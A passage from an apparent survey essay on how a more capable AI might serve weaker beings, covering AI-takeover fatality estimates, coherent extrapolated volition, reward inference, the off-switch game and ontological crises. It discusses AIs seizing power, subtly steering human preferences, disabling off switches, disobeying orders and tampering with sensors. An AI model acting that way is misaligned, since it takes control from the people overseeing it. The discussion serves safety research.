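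Soares replied that he was worried about creatures that wouldn't object. Their preferences might be inconsistent enough that they would endorse each change as it came but end up in a situation they would have rejected at the start. For example, someone might let an AI handle their bills, then choose their job, and later pick their friends. They might be pleased each time, but end up with a life that would once have appalled them. He compared this to giving teenagers the power to commit themselves permanently to whatever philosophy they held at the time.

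But a rejection in advance can't settle the matter. Plenty of people at twenty would be appalled by the life they will enjoy at fifty, and that alone doesn't show that something has gone wrong. It matters whether they changed because they learned things or because someone was steering them. Consulting people at each step, as Christiano suggested, would not reliably reveal such steering.

Another participant asked why a helper afraid of getting it wrong shouldn't leave the weaker species alone. People would survive being left alone by an AI as long as it left them enough to live on. But the ants in Conitzer's first memoir were dying of a fungus, and a helper who could have cured them would have failed them by staying away. Someone else pointed out that different interpretations of respecting a weak agent's preferences may still give the same answer about some options. For example, under most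 theories of welfare, the owner should treat the dog's tooth.

By the end, Soares put a little more weight on the possibility that an AI would keep existing people around and warp them in some direction it preferred, rather than kill them. He thought the argument plausibly supported a chance of at least one in a thousand, and said he wasn't sure where he would end up. His view on whether the AI would give people what they wanted hardly changed.

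### Staying alive at a billionth of the cost

Ryan Greenblatt's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, from September 2025, estimates how many people would die if AIs that defy their developers seized power. If the AIs then expanded industry as fast as they could, this would kill everyone by default, perhaps by boiling the oceans. Keeping people alive would probably delay the expansion by less than a month and use well under a billionth of the resources the AIs could eventually reach. Greenblatt thinks it about 85% likely that the AIs would have at least a small motivation to keep people alive, and about 20% likely that a small motivation would not be enough, so the chance that it exists and suffices is roughly 70%. He still expects about half of all people to die, partly because killing many of them might help the AIs win power in the first place. He calls these low-effort notes on a very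 speculative topic.

A commenter objected that an AI could care slightly about people without giving up even a slight share of its resources for them. Someone who values peaches at $5 and apples at five cents spends their whole fruit budget on peaches, rather than putting 1% of it toward apples. Similarly, a billionth of the reachable universe might be an entire galaxy, and an AI that cared slightly about people might care more about the galaxy. Greenblatt answered that he meant an AI that would give up small amounts of resources for people, which takes more than a weak preference that any larger gain would outweigh. He and the commenter partly meant different things by "slight caring." Nobody has much evidence on whether a trained AI would care in Greenblatt's sense.

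His estimates also count people as surviving in some bad outcomes. For example, an AI that cares about them only slightly might wreck the Earth and keep them in a shelter. He counts some other outcomes as death, including one in which an AI rewires everyone's brain to approve of it.

Soares returned to the subject in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. The supplement lists more ways an AI might care about people a little and still ruin their lives. Such an AI might grant spiteful wishes along with kind ones. It might separate people so that they couldn't hurt each other, or hold them for thousands of years to the values of the 2020s, when its training began. It might decide that all living things count nearly equally and build a paradise for nematodes, the tiny worms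 that are the most numerous animals. Or it might let people change over time but nudge them towards preferences of its own.

Christiano's test would rule out several of these. People would object to being separated, or to living under values they had outgrown, and an AI that responded to objections would stop. The nudging is harder to detect this way, because people might be content by the end. Soares and Yudkowsky say that these are examples, not predictions. A list of bad ways to care doesn't show how often training would produce them. They also concede that nobody would have to list every human desire correctly. In principle, developers could point an AI at whatever people are trying to do, or would be trying to do if they were wiser, although they think today's methods are nowhere near able to do this.

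### Coherent extrapolated volition

In 2004, Yudkowsky described a goal of this kind, which he called *coherent extrapolated volition*. An AI with this goal would do what people would want if "we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had grown up further together. It would act where people's extrapolated wishes agreed, and it would extrapolate those wishes in the way people wanted.

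This would deal with several of Soares's cases. Someone who wished for something that would kill them presumably wouldn't if they knew more. A person who would rather not be spiteful would be less spiteful in the extrapolation. An AI could also compare the end of a long chain of small changes with what people would have wanted before the first one. The proposal is a much more ambitious version of *substituted judgement*, in which someone deciding for an incapacitated patient asks what the patient would have chosen. Conitzer's council in memoir 7 attempts something similar for ants. The proposal sets a target but doesn't explain how to make an AI pursue it. The AI would also need to predict what billions of people would think under conditions none of them has experienced, and they would have no easy way to check its prediction.

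The usual proposal would have an AI extrapolate only what humans alive now would want after ideal reflection. Moret, in *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning*, argues that it should cover every sentient being, including animals and any digital minds that can feel. Moret compares the usual proposal to an AI that extrapolates only the wishes of the chief executive whose laboratory built it, or only those of men. The chief executive might turn out, after ideal reflection, to care about everyone equally, but most people would still refuse to take the risk, because everyone else's interests would count only as far as one person cared about them. Under the usual proposal, animals' interests would likewise count only as far as humans cared about them.

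Yudkowsky and the computer scientist Stuart Russell have both suggested that including only human wishes in an AI's goals may be enough to protect animals. If people would care about animals after reflecting, the AI will too. Russell adds that it is hard to see why humans should build a machine that cares more about animals than they do. Moret replies that people have caused immense suffering to animals in factory farms for the pleasure of eating them, which is a reason to doubt that their extrapolated wishes would protect animals well. Future humans might also spread wildlife to other planets because they enjoy nature, and if most wild lives contain more suffering than pleasure, this would spread suffering too.

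The comparison with the chief executive is persuasive about who should count. Every designer has to choose whom to include, and leaving out a being that the AI could hurt would be hard to justify. Moret doesn't conclude that developers should definitely try the wider version, because there may be stronger practical reasons against it. Including an animal in the extrapolation also may not be the best way to make it count. An AI could give weight to a fish's pain without asking what the fish would think if it knew more.

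### Extrapolating an infant or a fish

An infant will normally grow into someone who knows more and thinks faster, so there will be a real person whose wishes the assistant can try to predict. But upbringing affects who that person will be. The same baby might become a devout adult in one family and a secular adult in another, and be glad of it in either case, so an assistant that raised the baby would partly be choosing whose wishes it served.

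Soares's question about whether the baby should grow older has the same difficulty. The adult would almost certainly say yes, but that adult exists only if the baby grows older. Most people would let the baby grow up anyway, and they would be right to, but probably because growing up is good for babies. That is a judgement about welfare, and the extrapolation is merely consistent with it. The adult is also a poor guide to some of the baby's wants. Adults don't remember lying awake at four months old, and they might not mind having been left to cry if nothing came of it, even though the baby minds a lot at the time.

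Fish are harder, because no fish grows into a being with views on such things. A trout that knew which pools were short of oxygen would swim elsewhere and still be a trout, but one that could compare a short life in a river with a long one in a tank would, like the dog that understood infection, no longer be much like the original animal. Different ways of adding understanding might also produce different answers. Under Yudkowsky's definition, the AI would extrapolate people as they wish to be extrapolated. This helps with people because they have some views about how they would like to improve. A trout has none, so someone else has to decide how to extrapolate it and how far.

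An assistant could stop extrapolating early and correct only the trout's mistakes about oxygen, as the dog's owner does with the dog's mistakes about the vet. But it still wouldn't know whether the river would be better without pike. To answer questions like that, the assistant needs a view about what is good for trout, and extrapolation can make that view look like the trout's own.

### A minimum set of values

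Animal advocates who hope to influence AI have to decide which of these questions to answer in advance. Anima International's *What would an animal-aligned AI be aligned to?*, a 2026 newsletter post, proposes answering as few as possible. Developers would give AI a few broad values and leave the specific questions for it to answer once it is much more capable than people. As a possible minimum, the post suggests that AI should apply compassion and fairness to every being capable of suffering or autonomy, whatever it is made of.

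The division is based on how sure the writer is about each question. The writer puts 99.9% on treating sentient beings with compassion, 98% on treating animals as sentient, 85% on working to reduce suffering and increase happiness, 70% on abolishing the slaughter of animals for food, clothing and research, and 55% on one detail of how the capacity for welfare grows with the number of neurons. It would be rash to fix an answer to that last question permanently, especially if a better-informed mind could improve on it.

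Intelligence alone may not produce the broad values. The writer notes that many very intelligent people believe deeply in fairness and compassion but give animals almost no weight. Whether to lock in people's present beliefs also depends partly on whether moral realism is true. If it is, locking them in could do enormous harm by holding a superintelligence to people's mistakes.

An AI that accepts compassion for everyone still has much to decide. The post cites estimates by the research group Rethink Priorities of how much pleasure and suffering different animals can feel compared with a human. The middle estimate is 0.515 for a pig and 0.031 for a shrimp, so one pig counts for about 17 shrimps. But the range for a shrimp runs from 0 to 1.149, so a shrimp might not matter at all or might matter more than a person. A compassionate AI could reach very different conclusions about a shrimp farm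 depending on which value in that range it used. It could also still teach fish about friendship. Soares's objection still applies to the proposal, because the AI must choose among the many ways of caring. The proposal is a bet that a capable AI with the right broad values would choose well.

Training may not give a system even the broad values. The writer led a team that tested current AI models and found that most call animal welfare important when asked directly. They differed much more in whether they defended it when it conflicted with something else or the user pushed back. The writer suspects that such models have habits that depend heavily on context, rather than having general values, and that developers can't yet teach them to hold one principle at 98% and another at 85%. Developers could train them on many practical cases where the answer is fairly clear, such as buying higher-welfare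 eggs at a reasonable extra cost. Nobody knows whether a model trained this way would give good answers about abolishing predators.

Advocates would also need a way to tell whether an AI treats weaker beings well. One possibility is the "Shepherd Test", proposed in *The Ultimate Test of Superintelligent AI Agents* (Bouneffouf, Riemer and Varshney, 2025). It examines how a highly capable system relates to weaker agents, using human treatment of animals as the model. In one scenario, a household robot decides whether to guide a stuck cleaning robot or restrict its movements, and whether to let a robotic pet reach its charger. The test scores four things between 0 and 1: how much the system uses the weaker agents for its own goals, how far it controls them, how much care it gives them without direct benefit to itself, and how highly it ranks its own survival.

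To pass, a system must score well above one half on use, control and self-preservation, while the threshold for care only has to lie within a limited band. A competent sheep farmer would probably pass, but Hinton's ideal mother, who puts her baby's survival before her own and doesn't use the baby for anything, would fail. Bouneffouf and colleagues also write that an AI that passed would avoid "domesticating" humans, which is hard to reconcile with requiring so much control. They present the test partly as a way to detect when AI has crossed a potentially dangerous threshold. It makes more sense in that role, because passing would show that a system could manage weaker beings for its own purposes, which gives those beings no reason to favour it.

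## Formal models of inferring what a weaker agent wants

An assistant that cares about a weaker party still has to find out what that party wants. Computer scientists have built mathematical models of this task. The models leave out most of what makes a dog or a baby hard to understand, but they show which assumptions an assistant needs to infer what the party wants from what it chooses.

### Reward inference and assistance games

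In reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a *reward function*, a rule that scores what happens, and a machine learns to behave in ways that score well. In *reward inference*, or inverse reinforcement learning, an observer watches an agent behave and works out which reward function would explain the behaviour. Researchers have tried this on animals as well as people, as a later section describes.

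A robot that watches someone make coffee every morning can infer that they want coffee. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) describe two problems with relying on observation alone. First, the robot might start wanting coffee itself, when it should want the person to get what they want. Second, someone who makes coffee as efficiently as possible is a poor teacher. The robot would learn more if the person explained the steps, showed it where the spare coffee is and let it try, even if its first attempts fail.

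Their solution is the assistance game, in which a person and a robot share a goal that only the person knows. The game consists of:

- a set of world states $S$, a set of actions $A^H$ for the person and a set of actions $A^R$ for the robot;
- the probability $T(s' \mid s, a^H, a^R)$ of each next state, given the current state and both actions;
- a set $\Theta$ of possible goals, and a reward $R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$ that depends on the true goal $\theta$;
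- starting probabilities $P_0(s_0, \theta)$, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count.

Chance picks the starting state and the goal. The person sees $\theta$, while the robot knows only how likely each goal is. At every step both of them act, see what the other did and receive the same reward. The best pair of strategies maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t, a^H_t, a^R_t; \theta)\right]$$

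Because the person and the robot share the reward, both gain when the person teaches and the robot learns. Suppose the person values a paperclip at 0.49 and a staple at 0.51. The person makes two items while the robot watches, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. If the person ignored the robot, they would make two staples, worth 1.02. The robot would conclude that staples matter much more and make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If the person makes one of each instead, the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. The person gives up 0.02 in the first round to gain 4.1 in the second.

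This kind of teaching works only if the weaker party knows its own goal and has some idea of how the assistant will interpret its behaviour. A baby doesn't choose its cries to educate its parents, and the dog with the infected tooth has no ranking of root canals and extractions to teach. With such beings, the assistant mostly has to watch and guess. (Some machine assistants avoid inferring goals altogether, and a later section covers them.)

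### How much a choice reveals

The standard model of an imperfect chooser is the Boltzmann model from the first section, in which the chooser picks an option worth $U$ to it with probability proportional to $\exp(\beta U)$. Some papers below define $\beta$ as the amount of error, but here a higher $\beta$ always means a more reliable chooser.

Suppose one of two foods is worth 1 to a dog and the other is worth 0, and the owner has no idea which is which. The dog picks the better one with probability

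$$P(\text{better}) = \frac{e^{\beta}}{e^{\beta}+1}$$

This is 73% at $\beta = 1$ and 52.5% at $\beta = 0.1$. Each time the dog picks a food, the odds that this food is the better one go up by a factor of $e^\beta$, which adds $\beta$ to their natural logarithm. When the dog picks the other food, the owner has to take $\beta$ away again. The average evidence per choice is therefore

$$\beta \times \left[P(\text{better}) - P(\text{worse})\right] = \beta \tanh(\beta/2)$$

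The owner might want odds of 20 to 1 before buying a large sack. The natural logarithm of 20 is about 3. At $\beta = 1$ each choice supplies 0.46 on average, so the owner needs about 7 choices. At $\beta = 0.1$ the dog is ten times less reliable and each choice supplies only 0.005, so the owner needs about 600 choices, almost a hundred times as many. If the dog eats twice a day, that takes ten months.

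A dog that always chose the food it liked more would show its owner its preference in one choice, but never how strong that preference was, because it would choose the same way whether the difference was large or tiny. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) excludes perfectly consistent demonstrators for a similar reason: some randomness in the behaviour makes the reward identifiable.

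The calculation also assumes that the owner knows $\beta$. An owner who believes it is 1 when it is really 0.1 will be satisfied as soon as one food is three choices ahead. That takes about nine choices on average, and the owner will buy the wrong sack about 43% of the time.

With unlimited observation, the same mistake would be fairly harmless, because an observer with the wrong $\beta$ scales all the inferred values by the same factor, which leaves their order unchanged. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, report that the Boltzmann model is robust to any error of this kind. But they assume that the observer knows exactly how the agent behaves, so an assistant that has seen only a few choices can't rely on their result.

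### Opposite goals, same behaviour

The Boltzmann formula has a more basic ambiguity, because $\exp(\beta U)$ stays the same if $\beta$ and $U$ both change sign. A dog that tends to pick the food it likes less will therefore behave exactly like a dog with the opposite tastes that tends to pick the food it likes more. The owner needed only seven choices because the owner had assumed that $\beta$ was positive.

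Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a much more general result. They describe an agent by a reward function $R$ and a *planner* $p$, which turns any reward function into behaviour and contains all the agent's rationality and biases. A planner and reward function together fit the agent if $p(R) = \pi$, where $\pi$ is what the agent does in every possible situation. Even if the observer knows $\pi$ perfectly, so that no further observation could help, any reward function fits the behaviour when paired with the right planner.

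For example, at least four explanations fit a dog that pulls away from the clinic whenever it can:

- It wants to leave, and it is good at getting what it wants.
- It wants to stay, and it always does the opposite of what would get it what it wants. In symbols, $(p, R)$ has become $(-p, -R)$, where $-p$ is the planner that treats every reward function as its negative.
- It wants nothing, and it runs through a fixed routine.
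- In each situation it wants to do precisely the thing it does, and nothing else matters to it.

A scientist would normally choose the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. Turning a goal into its opposite takes only two minus signs, so the second explanation is about as simple as the first. The third and fourth are close to the simplest possible, since they need little more than a description of the behaviour. A sensible explanation probably needs more, because it has to specify how strong every bias is. In one experiment, irrelevant digits changed how much people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that sensible explanations are more complex but don't prove it. Even without that proof, the two minus signs show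 that simplicity can't be used to choose between a goal and its opposite.

People do infer one another's wants, and they often agree on what those wants are. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must therefore share beliefs about what people tend to want and what counts as a mistake, which they could not have learned from observation alone. The paper calls these beliefs *normative assumptions*, and one of them is that $\beta$ is positive. With enough such assumptions, an observer can again infer what an agent wants, though the accuracy of the inference depends on the assumptions.

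An observer can also choose between explanations by looking inside the agent. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, who has a very strong poker hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want his money and think she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and think from his confident play that he holds the one hand that beats hers. These opposite goals lead to the same call. If Alice were a program, an observer could check whether it estimated Bob's hand from the cards or from his manner. With a human Alice, the observer would first have to know what her brain activity represented.

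Asking her doesn't avoid the problem either, since her answer is also behaviour that has to be interpreted. People's accounts of their own values can change with something as trivial as the order of the questions.

We have good evolutionary reason to think that dogs don't pursue the opposite of what they want, since an animal that reliably did so with food would starve. This reasoning is much less helpful for ruling out partial mismatches between what dogs want and what they do. When a dog gorges on fatty scraps and is ill afterwards, its owner can say that it wanted the scraps more than it minded the illness, or that it failed to foresee the illness. Most owners would choose the second explanation, using assumptions that people developed largely by judging other people. These assumptions are probably less reliable for dogs and much less reliable for ants. An AI system that serves people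 would have a similar problem unless it had learned people's assumptions from them.

### When the assistant has the wrong model

Any assumption about how a chooser makes mistakes will be at least slightly wrong. Researchers have reached quite different conclusions about whether a small error in that assumption leads to only a small error in the inferred goal.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, have both bad and good news. They prove that a person can behave almost exactly as the observer's model predicts and still lead the observer to a badly wrong goal. But in the proof, the person deviates from the model at precisely the actions the observer happens to see, which would be an odd coincidence. Hong and colleagues then add a condition that rules out such cases, roughly that an action never becomes less attractive and then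 more attractive again as the reward changes steadily. In that case

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert \tilde\theta - \theta^* \rVert^2\right] \le \frac{2}{c}\, D$$

where $\tilde\theta$ is the inferred goal, $\theta^*$ is the true one, $D$ is the average gap between the person's behaviour and the model of it, and $c$ is larger when behaviour depends more sharply on the goal. If the model improves, this limit on the error comes down with it.

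They also tested the idea with human data. They trained a program to imitate ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft to a landing pad. The people tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. An observer that assumed near-perfect play made large errors about where the pad was, and the errors shrank steadily as the observer's model came closer to how people played. This is encouraging, though the observer had to infer only one number, the pad's position.

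Skalse and Abate are much less hopeful. They show that any error in the observer's estimate of how much the person discounts the future, however small, can make the inferred goal nearly unrelated to the true one. For example, if someone discounts the future at 10% a year, gaining \$100 now and losing \$110 in a year cancel out, so a goal that includes a million such pairs produces the same behaviour as a goal that includes none. For someone who discounts at 9%, each pair is a loss of about 92 cents in today's money, and a million of them would outweigh almost anything else.

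Few people have goals that contain a million cancelling pairs, which is a good reason not to treat this result as a forecast. Skalse and Abate consider every possible goal, and agree that an observer who could rule out strange goals might do better, though the observer would have to be sure of not ruling out the true one. They also criticise the condition that Hong and colleagues rely on, because nobody has shown that it usually holds. Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation problem where the condition doesn't hold.

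Skalse and Abate prove the same thing for errors about what the agent expects its actions to lead to. This result is the more worrying one when the capability gap is wide, because the more an assistant's understanding exceeds the weaker party's, the more chances it has to make such errors. For example, an owner who forgets that a dog doesn't know what the veterinary clinic is for will misread its refusal to go in.

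An approximate model of the right kind of error can still help a lot. In simulated decision problems and a simulated driving task, *Human irrationality* (2021) found that wrongly assuming Boltzmann errors made inferences much less accurate. In many cases, an observer who knew what kind of error the person made did much better than one who assumed Boltzmann errors, even if the observer was wrong about the error's size. For example, an observer might know that someone is short-sighted but not how short-sighted.

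Recent work has therefore modelled particular kinds of error. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) describes a simulated driver who can't attend to everything on the road. The researchers tried to explain the driver's behaviour by adding unknown rewards, random choices and a different discount rate. In one case this was not enough, because the driver hit things it hadn't noticed, and no adjustment to what it wanted accounted for the collisions. *More Than Irrational* (2025) attributes apparently irrational behaviour to imperfect memory. It assumes that both the person and the observer know how the world works, so it doesn't deal with false beliefs like the dog's.

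Some people are still learning what they like, such as the viewer trying different kinds of film in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026). If the observer can assume only that the viewer's average loss from poor choices shrinks towards zero, it can learn which option is best but has no guarantee of learning what the others are worth. Similarly, a parent might know a toddler's favourite food but not what to offer when the shop has run out of it. If the observer can also assume that the viewer follows the Boltzmann model with steadily improving estimates, it can learn the other values too.

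Researchers have also begun to correct for bias when training chatbots. Developers train these partly on people's choices between pairs of answers, usually with the same $\beta$ for every choice. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) instead uses an AI judge to estimate how likely each choice is to reflect a cognitive bias, and lowers $\beta$ when bias seems likely. In one well-known example of such a bias, people read about Linda, a former student activist, and most say she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which is impossible because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. When trained on data in which biased choices outnumbered sound ones by three to one, models with the adjustment picked the biased answer less often than models without it.

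For some kinds of bias, the AI judge consistently got the direction wrong, so the researchers used 20 labelled examples of each kind to decide when to flip its verdict. This is a small practical case of the ambiguity that Armstrong and Mindermann describe, and human labels resolved it. People could label the examples easily because the test questions had right answers, but nobody has a similar set of answers for what a baby wants.

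### When to let the weaker party decide

An assistant that is unsure what the weaker party wants can let it decide. Suppose the assistant has thought of something to do, which is good for the weaker party (worth $+1$) with probability $q$ and otherwise bad (worth $-1$). If it simply acts, it can expect

$$q - (1-q) = 2q - 1$$

It could instead propose the act and let the weaker party accept or refuse it. The weaker party judges correctly with probability $p$, and a refusal is worth 0. It accepts a good act with probability $pq$ and a bad one with probability $(1-p)(1-q)$, so deferring is worth

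$$pq - (1-p)(1-q) = p + q - 1$$

Deferring therefore beats acting only when $p$ is greater than $q$. If the assistant is 90% sure and the weaker party is right 80% of the time, acting is worth 0.8 and deferring is worth 0.7. If the weaker party is right 95% of the time, deferring is worth 0.85. If the weaker party can only guess, so that $p$ is one half, deferring is worth half as much as acting. As the capability gap widens, $q$ should rise, and $p$ should fall towards one half for acts the weaker party can't understand, so an assistant that followed this rule would consult the weaker party less and less.

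The calculation is a simplified version of a game in which a robot may or may not let people switch it off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyzes the full version. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait for a person to decide whether to switch it off. If the person always judges correctly, they will stop only bad acts, so the robot never loses by waiting, and it gains if it is unsure whether the act would be good or bad. A robot that wants what is good for the person therefore has no reason to disable the switch.

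The robot has less reason to wait for the person's decision when the person makes mistakes. In the paper's model, the person errs less often when more is at stake. The robot's incentive to wait grows with its uncertainty about the value of the act and with how closely the person's decision follows that value. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. They think the car shouldn't let the toddler switch it off, because a toddler could hardly tell whether anything was wrong with the driving.

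*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) extends the argument to a long series of orders. It shows that a robot with a correct model of the person does at least as well by inferring what the person wants as by following every order, and does better unless the person is perfectly rational. In the paper's simulations, such a robot obeyed less and less over time, until it followed only the orders that were best for the person. Less rational people eventually gained more from this, but the robot took longer to learn what they wanted.

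The results change when the robot's model omits something the person cares about. The robot may then be unable to explain an order by any goal it can represent, so it treats the order as a mistake. Similarly, an owner who can't smell what is wrong with a bowl of food may think a dog is refusing it out of fussiness. In the simulations, robots with incomplete models disobeyed too often, and people could have been better off with a blindly obedient robot. Robots whose models included irrelevant considerations obeyed more than necessary but still did better than blindly obedient ones.

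Milli and colleagues propose a way for a robot to check its model. The robot obeys the first ten orders and records how many its own method would have led it to follow if each were the only order it had received. If its model is adequate, it should agree with nearly all of them. Otherwise, the model is probably missing something and the robot should keep obeying. They recommend that designers make robots err on the side of obedience for now.

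This advice bears on the weakest part of the deference calculation, the assistant's own estimate of $q$. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) draws the value of the act from a probability distribution, but a real assistant isn't given the correct distribution. Suppose it believes that $q$ is 0.99 when it is really 0.6, and people judge correctly 80% of the time. It will act and get 0.2 on average, when deferring would have averaged 0.4. Its confidence also depends on its model of people, so a serious error in that model can make it more confident and less willing to accept correction. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that overconfident robots will be hard to correct and underconfident ones ineffective. They also find that making a robot willing to wait sacrifices more value when it has more options, as a very capable assistant would.

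The rule also changes if mistakes are much worse than successes are good. If a bad act costs $L$ instead of 1, deferring beats acting when

$$L \times \frac{p}{1-p} > \frac{q}{1-q}$$

An assistant that is 99% sure an act is good should still consult someone who is right only 60% of the time if a bad act would do at least 66 times as much harm as a good one would do good. This is a fairly strong reason for an AI system to ask before doing anything drastic, even if it expects to be right. This reasoning only works if the people it asks judge better than chance, which a toddler may not.

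The calculation also gives no value to being consulted in itself. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a robot that served people's preferences as well as possible would take control away from them whenever they were irrational. They add that their model doesn't yet capture self-determination. Many adults would accept somewhat worse results to run their own lives, and an assistant with this information would have to count the loss of control as a harm. It is less clear how much a baby loses when its parents don't consult it.

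### Are preferences the right thing to infer?

All these models assume that the weaker party has a fixed goal for the assistant to discover. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think this is often false even of adults. A reward function gives every outcome a number, which implies that a person can compare any two outcomes. But someone torn between a job abroad and staying near an ageing parent may be just as torn after the employer adds \$500 to the salary. If the two options had been exactly equal, the extra money should have settled it. An observer using the Boltzmann model would conclude from the person's indecision that the options were worth about the same.

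Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also argue that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, such as loyalty or ambition, and that these preferences change over time and between situations. A record of choices doesn't include those reasons. They conclude that reward inference suits only narrow tasks in which people are willing to measure everything on one scale. For broader help, they propose that AI systems follow the norms of a good assistant, as described in the first section.

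This objection is even more persuasive for a baby, which has hardly begun to form preferences about most of what its parents decide. But an assistant that follows norms still has to infer wants, because a good nanny is expected to find out why the baby is crying. It also has to learn the norms, and if it does so by watching nannies, it must work out which of their habits people approve of and which are lapses. This is Armstrong and Mindermann's problem again. Norms would give the assistant a better target, but it would still need assumptions about people's mistakes.

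The negative results in this field apply to real assistants more reliably than the positive ones. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that even an observer with perfect knowledge of behaviour needs normative assumptions, so a real assistant, which sees far less, needs them too. The arguments for letting people decide assume that the weaker party knows what it wants and can recognise a good proposal, and both become less likely as the gap in capability widens. Assistance games also make the problem easier than it is in life, because the person and the robot describe the world with the same list of states and actions, whereas a dog and its owner do not.

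## Translating between the concepts of weaker and stronger minds

A dog and its owner think about an infected tooth in different terms. The owner's concepts include bacteria and pulp, which the dog's presumably don't, and the dog may distinguish smells that the owner can't. Each has its own *conceptual framework*, the set of concepts a mind uses to represent the world and what it wants, which alignment writers call an ontology. The assistant has to work out what the weaker party's wants correspond to in the assistant's framework, and may find nothing there that matches.

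### Matching, splitting and missing concepts

Some concepts carry over easily between weaker and stronger minds. A thirsty dog wants the water in its bowl, and the owner's knowledge that water consists of hydrogen and oxygen doesn't change what would satisfy the dog. Even minds with very different histories can share concepts. AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself and never saw a human game. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) nevertheless found many strong correspondences between human chess concepts and what the program's neural network had learned to represent.

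Other concepts in a weaker mind correspond to two separate concepts in a stronger one. The dog wants the bad thing in its mouth to go away. Its owner distinguishes the pain from the infection, and knows that the infection can continue after the nerve dies and the pain stops. The dog has never had a reason to tell the two apart, so there may be no answer to which one it meant. Similarly, for most of history people didn't have to ask whether death was a matter of the heart or the brain. Then ventilators made it possible for a heart to keep beating after the brain had permanently stopped, and families who wanted doctors to keep someone alive had to decide what they meant by "alive".

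Some concepts refer to nothing. Suppose a widow leaves food out because she wants her husband's ghost to be happy. An assistant that knows there are no ghosts can't fulfil that want. It could look for a related want to serve, such as her wish to honour him, but she may have cared only about the ghost. Conitzer raises this example in a footnote to memoir 6, where humans must preserve whatever the ants hold sacred. Human surrogates have faced a similar problem when deciding for a patient who heard angels. The stronger mind can also have concepts that the weaker one lacks. In memoir 5, the antifungal was off limits because nothing in the ants' framework corresponded to it.

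### Ontological crises

*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) points out that an artificial agent can have this problem without serving anyone else. Suppose its programmers tell it to keep a room at a certain temperature and define temperature by the movement of atoms. If the agent then adopts quantum physics, in which atoms are not basic objects, its goal may no longer have a clear meaning. De Blanc calls this an *ontological crisis*. The programmers could avoid it by defining the goal in terms of what the agent senses, since its senses stay the same when its theory of physics changes. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because the programmers care about the room, and an agent whose goal is a sensor reading may tamper with the sensor.

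De Blanc's alternative is to carry the goal across with a map. Let $U$ be the value of each state in the old model, and let $\phi(s_0 \mid s_1)$ be the probability that the new model's state $s_1$ corresponds to the old model's state $s_0$. The agent can then value a new state by averaging over the old states it might correspond to:

$$U_{\text{new}}(s_1) = \sum_{s_0} \phi(s_0 \mid s_1)\, U(s_0)$$

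To find $\phi$, a program searches for two maps, one in each direction, that let each model stand in for the other. For example, the agent can translate its present state into the old model, use that model to predict what a step to the right will do, and translate the result back. The answer should be as close as possible to what the new model predicts directly. The two models should also agree about what the agent will see.

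De Blanc tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four cells and wants to stand at the right end. It can step left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then learns that the corridor has five cells. The table gives the best map from ten runs of the program, with probabilities rounded, and the value of each new cell. The last column is for an agent that wanted to stand in the old cell 3 instead.

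| New cell | Corresponds to | Value if the goal was the right-hand end | Value if the goal was old cell 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | old cell 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | old cell 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | old cell 2 or 3, about equally likely | 0 | ½ |
| 4 | old cell 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | old cell 4 | 1 | 0 |

The agent goes to the new right-hand end, as most people would expect. The ends are easy to match because the agent can see them. The other goal is harder to translate because old cell 3 was both third from the left and second from the right, and these are different cells in the longer corridor. The map favours the cell that is second from the right, although the agent's goal didn't distinguish between the two.

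The method also gives an answer when a concept refers to nothing. Suppose the old model contains two kinds of haunted house, one with a happy ghost and one with an unhappy ghost, which look the same and never change into each other. The new model contains only a house. Since $\phi$ must match every new state to something, the best-fitting map treats the house as equally likely to be either kind. If a happy ghost was worth 1 and an unhappy one 0, the house is now worth ½ whatever the agent does, so the ghost stops affecting the agent's choices. This is probably the right result for a robot, but it would be a rather dismissive way to treat the widow.

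De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc and hopes that others will find better ones. It works only for models with a finite number of states, becomes impractical for large models, and assumes that the agent's senses and actions don't change. Applying it between two minds is even harder. De Blanc's agent has access to both models, but a dog's owner has to guess the dog's model from its behaviour, and they have different senses.

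### The pointers problem

In *The Pointers Problem*, a 2020 forum post, the alignment researcher John Wentworth describes what happens when an AI has to serve wants that are defined in terms of someone else's model of the world. People mostly value things they infer rather than observe directly, which statisticians call *latent variables*. Their eyes receive light, but they care about trees, cars and other people. Someone may want a friend who went missing ten years ago to be living happily, and never find out whether the friend is.

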